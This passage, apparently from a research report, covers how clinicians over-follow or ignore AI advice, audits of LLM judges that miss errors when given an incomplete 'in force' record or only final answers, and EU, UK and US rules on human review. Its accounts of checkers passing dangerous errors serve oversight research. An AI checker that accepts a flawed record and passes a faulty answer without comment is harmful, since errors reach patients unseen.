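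Earlier trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did help physicians, but physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. Most such trials use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out, so they provide little evidence about how doctors use advice while talking to a patient.

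### A trial with patients in Kenya

Improving the written plan does not guarantee that patients recover sooner. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this at the 16 Penda Health clinics where doctors had earlier reviewed records of a model's advice. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool. It still used GPT-4o but now checked the officer's notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern.

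The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

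The group with the tool had a higher raw failure rate but lower adjusted odds. This can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back unwell, the raw rates are misleading.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

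Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often judged the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, including what the officer did about each one.

| Experts' finding | Alerts |
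|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's decision clinically justified | 284 |
| Officer's decision not justified | 716 |

The experts rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe, yet judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Those 716 decisions could include following bad advice as well as ignoring good advice, but most must have involved ignoring good advice. The officer fully followed the advice in at most 195 of them, and at most 82 involved advice that the experts did not rate as safe. In at least 439, therefore, the officer ignored some or all of the advice even though the experts rated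 it definitely or mostly safe.

Some officers may have had good reasons that aren't in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But 439 is a minimum, and unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of these cases.

The red alerts can't show whether officers catch what the model misses, because they cover only problems that the model flagged. To find out, the experts would have needed to review consultations in which the signal was green but the notes had a serious gap.

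### Advice with planted errors

Researchers measure over-reliance by deliberately putting errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other group's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

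| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If those cases accounted for the whole drop, the drop within them was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. That is a large effect for physicians who had just been trained to look for such errors.

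The trial's explanation for the drop in scores is automation bias, but it had no group working without AI. A physician who spotted the bad advice, ignored it and worked alone might still score lower than one who had correct advice. Some of the drop may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Losing good advice can hardly explain a fall to 20%, because radiologists normally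 read mammograms without such suggestions. However, the experiment did not use a language model, and the researchers wrote the wrong suggestions themselves.

Warnings about a model's accuracy seem to help people who work with its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

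The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light works only if the three models detect the error. If they make the same mistake, as models did in the legal citation test, the light will probably be green.

### Over-reliance and under-use in the same study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured whether physicians accepted too much advice or too little, which an average score cannot show. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a retrieval system, CORA, along with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

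| Situation | What the physician should do | Did so when a source seemed to support CORA | Did so when none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In total, physicians took good advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted bad advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Although the two failure rates were almost equal, physicians refused good advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, because CORA was right much more often than wrong in these disagreements. Over-reliance did more harm overall only if each wrong switch was more than about 3.6 times as harmful as each refusal (61/17).

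Physicians switched answers more often when a source seemed to support CORA's answer, whether or not CORA was right. This is a serious problem for systems that present citations as a safeguard. But the physicians judged the support themselves, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources seem more supportive, and the 35% is based on only 23 decisions. The study was also not randomized. Everyone answered alone first, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from considering the question a second time.

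Errors are much more common in studies that plant them than in the output of a good system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an image model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A hospital with a less accurate model should not expect a rate as low as 0.2%.

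These studies can be read as showing that human review is too weak to rely on. Even physicians with special training did worse when the advice contained errors, and people were more likely to give up right answers when the advice came with a citation that looked good. The studies can also be read as showing that reviewers reject too much good advice, as in the Kenyan clinics and the NOHARM study. The remedy would be more scepticism under the first reading and more trust under the second.

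Both readings are right, but neither remedy is enough. CORA's results show that the physicians had trouble telling good advice from bad. Telling them to trust CORA less would probably have prevented some of the 17 wrong switches but added to the 61 refusals, and telling them to trust it more would have done the reverse. A signal that varies from case to case, like the traffic light, is more promising because it can reduce both errors. Researchers should still report the two error rates separately, since a red light on good advice could increase under-use.

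Whether people should follow a model's advice more often depends on how often the advice is right. When experts rate 92% of the advice as safe, using the advice too little is the more common error. With a tool like the one that reviewed contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, following the advice more often would have been a mistake.

The timing of model advice may also matter. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but they were more easily misled when they saw the model's output early. They also sometimes failed to adopt correct suggestions. Writing down a diagnosis before looking at the model's answer takes little effort and leaves a record of any change.

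### Papers that people had missed

People can also use a model to check their own work. A systematic review summarises all the research on a question, and its writers must first read hundreds of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compares people's decisions with those of language models in six software engineering reviews covering more than 1,000 papers, and examines every disagreement to find its cause.

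Five of the 108 listed disagreements were attributed to human error. In four of these, people had rejected a relevant paper and changed their minds after reading a model's reasons. One paper was about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, exactly the topic of the review. Both human screeners had missed it, though both models had kept it.

Far more often, in about 45 cases, at least one model rejected a paper that people had kept. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that the company was not part of the software industry. But this comparison favours people, because Mäntylä and colleagues treated the human decision as correct unless the screeners changed their minds. A model's reasons might also have led the screeners to change a correct decision, although the time-pressure example looks like a genuine oversight.

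Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using models to double-check human decisions, and concentrating on borderline papers to save effort. They have not yet tested whether this improves a review. Double-checking also cannot find a paper that people and models both wrongly reject, because they do not disagree about it. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and, in one review, Claude Haiku 4.5, all small and now old.

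### Wrong statements and missing ones

A paper missed in screening is easier to find than a test missing from a treatment plan, because screening records a yes or no for every paper, while a treatment plan does not list every test it leaves out.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias in a similar way. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. Clinicians can therefore overlook something in their decisions because the model's advice left it out.

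Readers can check a wrong statement, such as the false flood score in the clinic example, but they will notice a missing point only if they think of it themselves.

Reviewers do better when they already know what a document should contain. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has dictated a note can compare it with what they remember saying. But the paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

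An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, tested whether physicians would catch both kinds of error. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted inaccuracies or harmful omissions. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

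Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements, between a quarter and a third of each. This suggests that people may not share the particular weakness with omissions that the team found in model judges. But four faulty drafts are too few to settle this, and the patient's message may have made gaps easier to notice by showing what the reply had to address.

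Having the source at hand helps reviewers find omissions, but they still miss many. Fox and colleagues cite another study, in which clinicians with the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions, and regard that figure as optimistic. The figure also does not cover points missing from both the text and the source.

None of these studies gave people a comparison of options with a whole criterion missing. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to either the clinic table without flood risk or the table with the false score of 9, then count how many in each group noticed the problem. It would need about 290 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 20% and 30%. The largest studies of clinicians described here each had about 100 participants in total.

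A list of possible omissions lets reviewers check written items instead of having to notice what is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool that lists facts a model may have left out of a summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians independently reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. For 24 of them, the clinicians agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission.

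The study did not test whether the clinicians would have found these omissions without the list. The clinicians also often disagreed about which omissions mattered. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both confirmed only 71 of these, or about half.

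## Audits of language models used as checkers

Human reviewers miss errors and are slow and expensive, so many organisations use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to check the first. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes one that took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of medical advice in Rwanda, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid clinicians $9.17 for each answer they rated, while the most expensive of five models cost about 12 cents per answer.

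A language model used as a judge can score an answer on a scale, for example from 1 to 5 for completeness. It can also choose the better of two answers, or pass or fail a single answer on safety. A bad score or choice may lead a hospital to buy the worse system, and a wrong pass can let a dangerous error reach a patient.

### A trusted record with a gap

An answer can quote a regulation correctly and still be wrong because a newer regulation has replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether LLM judges catch this error. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards, because the publisher records which RFC replaced which.

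The researchers picked 48 cases in which one document had replaced another. For each, they wrote a question about which document covers a topic on a certain date, and an answer that cited the replaced document. For example, RFC 6312 came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title, so an answer that cites RFC 6312 for October 2026 is wrong.

A judge could catch all 48 errors by objecting to every old document, so the researchers also wrote correct answers. Some of these answers cited the old document for a date before its replacement existed. Others cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

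The judge received the titles and dates of both documents and their abstracts, minus any sentence that announced the replacement. In some runs it also received a line from a record that gave the cited document's status. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

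| Errors caught out of 24 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts alone | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Damaged record, "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Damaged record, "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Damaged record, labelled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Damaged record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

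The texts were the same in every row. To find the error in them, a judge has to compare two abstracts and infer that one document replaced the other. The record gives a short, definite answer, and a judge that accepts it has no reason to compare the abstracts. Gemini missed the error 23 times with the "in force" line, and each time it gave a pass without comment, so a user would have had no hint of a conflict.

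Even a true statement in the record can cause this. "No replacement recorded" is literally true of a record with a gap, but with that wording the models recovered few of the catches they had lost.

Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable, and it prevented some false alarms. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated. With the record, it objected to none. The warning restored most of its correct objections but also all eight false ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two case by case.

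With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup with no language model would have caught all 48. A firm that tests its judge only with a complete record therefore learns almost nothing about the judge. The firm could delete some entries from the record and repeat the test.

A second random choice of deletions gave similar results, with Gemini's catches falling from 22 to 4. The experiment covers only one collection and 36 different deleted links. New RFCs also tend to repeat much of the old abstract, which makes replacements easier to spot. A contract amendment may not resemble the original contract, so judges could do worse there even without a record.

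### Errors that the judge cannot see

A judge may also fail because it receives too little information. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that order tests and drugs in a simulated hospital system. One type of error was ordering a drug without first checking the required laboratory result. Six judges assessed the faulty runs and the correct originals separately.

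When the judges received only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and did not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When they were given the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, they flagged faulty runs about 75 percentage points more often than correct ones.

Simple software rules caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks but none of the 60 wrong clinical codes, while a majority vote of the judges caught all 60. Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the planted errors.

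A good judge can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. At 1%, there are 99 correct runs for every faulty one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones.

In clinical notes, missing facts are much harder for language model judges to catch than wrong ones. Fox and colleagues gave the judges notes with one error each, along with the transcript of the consultation. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts.

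*One note in three* (2026) found that having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The better of two versions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. It did better on omissions graded critical, catching 58.9% of them.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Many studies judge a checker by how often it agrees with an expert. Suppose an expert and a model each review 100 letters to patients and fail five of them.

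| | Model fails the letter | Model passes the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert fails the letter | 1 | 4 |
| Expert passes the letter | 4 | 91 |

The model and the expert agree on 92 of the 100 letters, but the model passed four of the five letters that the expert failed. Most of the agreement arises because almost every letter is fine. If each had picked five letters to fail at random, they would agree on average on (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905, or 90.5%, of the letters.

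Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the expert and the model had each failed 50 letters and still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84.

Readers therefore need both the agreement rate and kappa. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that evaluated answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Those figures imply chance agreement of only about 53%, so this judge did much better than the one in the example.

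Kappa can be very low when one verdict is rare, so some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet's coefficient is 0.91 for the 100 letters, but a model that passed every letter would score 0.95 on it and 0 on kappa. For a safety check, it is best to report both how many bad letters the judge caught and how many good letters it failed.

### Replacing a panel of experts

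Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined what would change if a German hospital replaced its expert panels with a language model judge. They tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers. For each form of judging, they chose a model and prompt that matched the experts well and compared the model's verdicts with the panel's.

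| Form | Texts | Effect of replacing the panel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choosing | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Passing or failing | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

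The 57.2% includes small changes, such as a 4 instead of a 5, and a different panel of experts would have changed some ratings too. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because a hospital that relied on the judge's scores could easily overestimate how accurate its summaries were. On average, the judge rated the report summaries 0.66 points too high for accuracy and 1.31 too high for conciseness, but 0.48 too low for thoroughness.

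When choosing between discharge summaries, the experts preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the model-written one 7.4% of the time. The judge chose the model-written one 33.7% of the time. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Order also mattered in the emergency department experiment.

The judge favoured model-written text more than the experts did, but human bias may explain some of the gap. The experts could usually tell which summary a person had written, and Williams and colleagues found that clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family.

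The judge that missed only 10% of the errors did so by also flagging many sections that the experts had passed. A version of the same model with step-by-step reasoning raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the errors. The weakest combination of model and prompt caught 13%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that the best judges might help select texts for expert review but should not work alone.

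### Lenient and harsh judges in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues compared five language-model judges with six Rwandan clinicians on about 3,000 answers to health workers' questions. Both groups rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as possible harm, missing information and fit with local conditions. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

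| Judge | Criteria matched | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Too harsh (8 criteria) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Too lenient (8 criteria) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed |

Combining the judges with the best set of weights raised the number of matches to five. Even five is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores.

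A model can also match a clinician's average score while disagreeing on individual answers. For example, a model that gave every good answer a 3 and every bad answer a 5 could have the same average as a clinician who did the opposite. For individual answers, the average kappa between a model and a clinician was only 0.22.

All the judges failed at scoring demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, although clinicians saw a problem in some. Most judges' scores also differed more from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so a hospital that switches judges could raise or lower every score even if the answers stayed the same. The visa experiment had the same problem when a stricter judge marked the same answers.

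Leniency also appears in pass-or-fail checks. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 drafted messages. A basic language-model judge found errors in 43, and a version that could look up similar past messages found them in 36. The judges flagged fewer errors of clinical reasoning than the physicians did but far more errors of style, so leniency alone does not explain the disagreement.

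### Searching the guidelines themselves for errors

A model that checks advice against a guideline will pass advice that repeats the guideline's mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) used models to look for such mistakes in 28 recently updated German cancer guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, GPT o4-mini-high checked the list, and the researchers then verified the remaining ones.

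The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, including misspelt drug regimens. They also found substantive errors in most guidelines. One was in the formula for the Sokal score, which helps doctors choose the first treatment for a type of leukaemia. The error could make a high-risk patient look low-risk. None of the errors posed an immediate danger to life.

This is a good use of a judge because a person can check each flag against the text. Verification took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline, and the models cost less than 50 cents. Knauer and colleagues describe the precision as high but don't report what percentage of flags were correct. They also did not search the guidelines fully themselves, so nobody knows how many errors the models missed.

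In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), an automated checker looked for facts that a model had added to or dropped from doctors' messages. Reviewers confirmed 83.6% of its flags for added facts and 72.7% of its flags for missing ones. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), models flagged 279 of 1,047 items in a medical test's answer key as likely errors. A physician reviewed seven of these flags and agreed with all of them, but seven are too few to establish what share of the other 272 are correct.

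The models needed a clear instruction to look for errors. When Knauer and colleagues asked them to draft a guideline update instead, the models copied an invalid trial number from a published paper.

### The reply that people disagree too

Defenders of LLM judges can fairly object that experts are an unreliable standard. The average kappa between the Rwandan clinicians was only 0.32, even though they discussed their scores until they were at most one point apart. Their agreement would probably have been lower without the discussion.

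Some judges also agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, as NOHARM's automated grader did. Pakull and colleagues cite a fact-checking system that agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between any two clinicians was 88.5%. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) compared graders on four measures of medical calculation. The model agreed with experts more often than they agreed with one another on two measures and less often on the other two. These are raw percentages, so they may include a lot of chance agreement.

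The strongest results come from narrow questions. Williams and colleagues contrast their findings with OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. In HealthBench, the model checks whether an answer meets a specific requirement for that case, such as stating a drug's dose. This is easier than giving a general score for missing information, but someone has to write the requirements first.

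The reply is right about quality scores, where there may be no single correct rating, so a judge that differs from one clinician by a point has not necessarily made a mistake. The reply is much weaker for errors with a known answer. The replaced RFCs and the skipped laboratory checks were wrong regardless of expert opinion, and judges missed many of them when they had a faulty record or too little information.

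As in the legal citation test, agreement among models is only weak evidence that they are right. In Rwanda, the models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.53) much more than with the clinicians (0.22). In the hospital simulation, combining six judges worked only slightly better than using the best single judge, because their errors overlapped.

Disagreement between judges can help identify wrong claims that a checker has accepted. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims about heart treatment that an automated checker had accepted. They found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second judge had disputed and 2.2% of the others. Only five of the 100 claims were wrong, so the exact rates are uncertain. One wrong claim gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, which a reader could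 easily miss without checking the guideline.

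## Rules and proposals for human review

Automated checkers miss some errors that people then need to catch, and several laws require human involvement in some AI-assisted decisions. These laws mostly address whether a reviewer can question and overrule an output, and they help much less when the output omits a criterion.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed requirements. They apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients and AI in some regulated products.

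The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule that output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Michael McDonald would not have met the requirement for authority, since DOGE rejected his objections to ending humanities grants.

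The Act requires oversight while a system is in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing, migration and asylum.

None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as triage and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

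Neither article requires overseers to look for points the system left out. Article 14 mentions detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but a clinic table that omits flood risk looks normal. Article 26 comes closer, because an organisation that controls the input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A regulator could perhaps apply that to a missing flood map, although the wording fits skewed data better.

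Organisations may also meet the duty in their documents but not in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible but not whether that person has time for the review.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

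Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

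A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an employee signs it. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The package that amended the AI Act also included proposals to change the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation after the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026.

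The UK has already changed its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most kinds of significant decision by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement".

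The right to state a view is the most useful of these provisions for finding missing points, because the person affected may know something that nobody entered. But people usually exercise it after the decision, and it does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. In UK asylum cases, for example, a caseworker decides each claim, so the Home Office can treat the decision as human, and the claimant never sees the summary that may have left out an important fact.

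### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It updates a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and it does not require anyone to check that they review the advice.

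FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain description of the software's purpose, its inputs, and how its developers built and tested it. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it will regulate such software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

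The guidance deals with missing points more directly than the other rules do. It lists omissions among the errors that automation bias can cause. It also recommends that the output show when input data is missing, corrupted or unexpected. In one example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure states whether any expected information was absent from the patient's record.

That would reveal a laboratory result that the software looked for and did not find, but not a test that the developers never thought to include.

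Another part of the guidance could make omissions harder to notice. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Showing one option is reasonable when the alternatives are inappropriate, but software that has overlooked an alternative, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the Kenyan clinics, will also show only one.

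### Federal agencies in the United States

On April 3, 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued instructions to federal agencies on using AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to services.

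Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment for concerns or gaps. The agency must also train the people who use the system and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, it must offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. The instructions do not specify what information the overseer needs or whether review must come before the decision takes effect.

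The independent reviewer looks for gaps in the assessment of the system, so nobody is required to look for gaps in each output. Vought recognises that risks can arise when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", but none of the required practices is aimed at such cases.

The words "principal basis" can also be interpreted in different ways. In the humanities case, the government said ChatGPT had only highlighted relevant context. An agency that described its tool this way could conclude that the rules do not apply. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

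Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that compliance was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The new label may be correct for general office software, but the public inventory doesn't contain enough information to tell.

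### Does required oversight protect bad tools?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. According to Green, people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, yet the requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable because a person is officially in charge. That person may then take the blame for a choice that vendors and senior officials made.

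Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review and approve these justifications.

The humanities grants fit his argument well, because McDonald's name on the termination letters made the decisions look like those of an experienced official.

Human checks improved risk-of-bias ratings and speech-recognition notes, where reviewers could compare the output with a trial report or their own memory. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in saying there is no evidence that human oversight works. But the evidence is much weaker for reviewers who have only the model's answer.

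Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, in particular those that remain after a supplier has met the other requirements, so a reviewer does not replace testing. This is a good answer to the claim that the law itself excuses bad tools, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what organisations will do, since naming a reviewer takes much less work than running a test.

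Another reply is that Green's remedy also depends on agencies being honest about their tools. If they can avoid the federal rules by relabeling a tool, they could presumably write a weak justification too. Public approval would make this harder. The federal instructions require agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a listed use is not high-impact, but nobody outside the government has to approve those waivers or decisions.

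Green is right that having a reviewer is not evidence that a tool is safe. But removing the reviewer would not fix a bad tool, and would leave affected people with nobody to hear their objections. A more useful reform is to require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

### Earning the right to delegate

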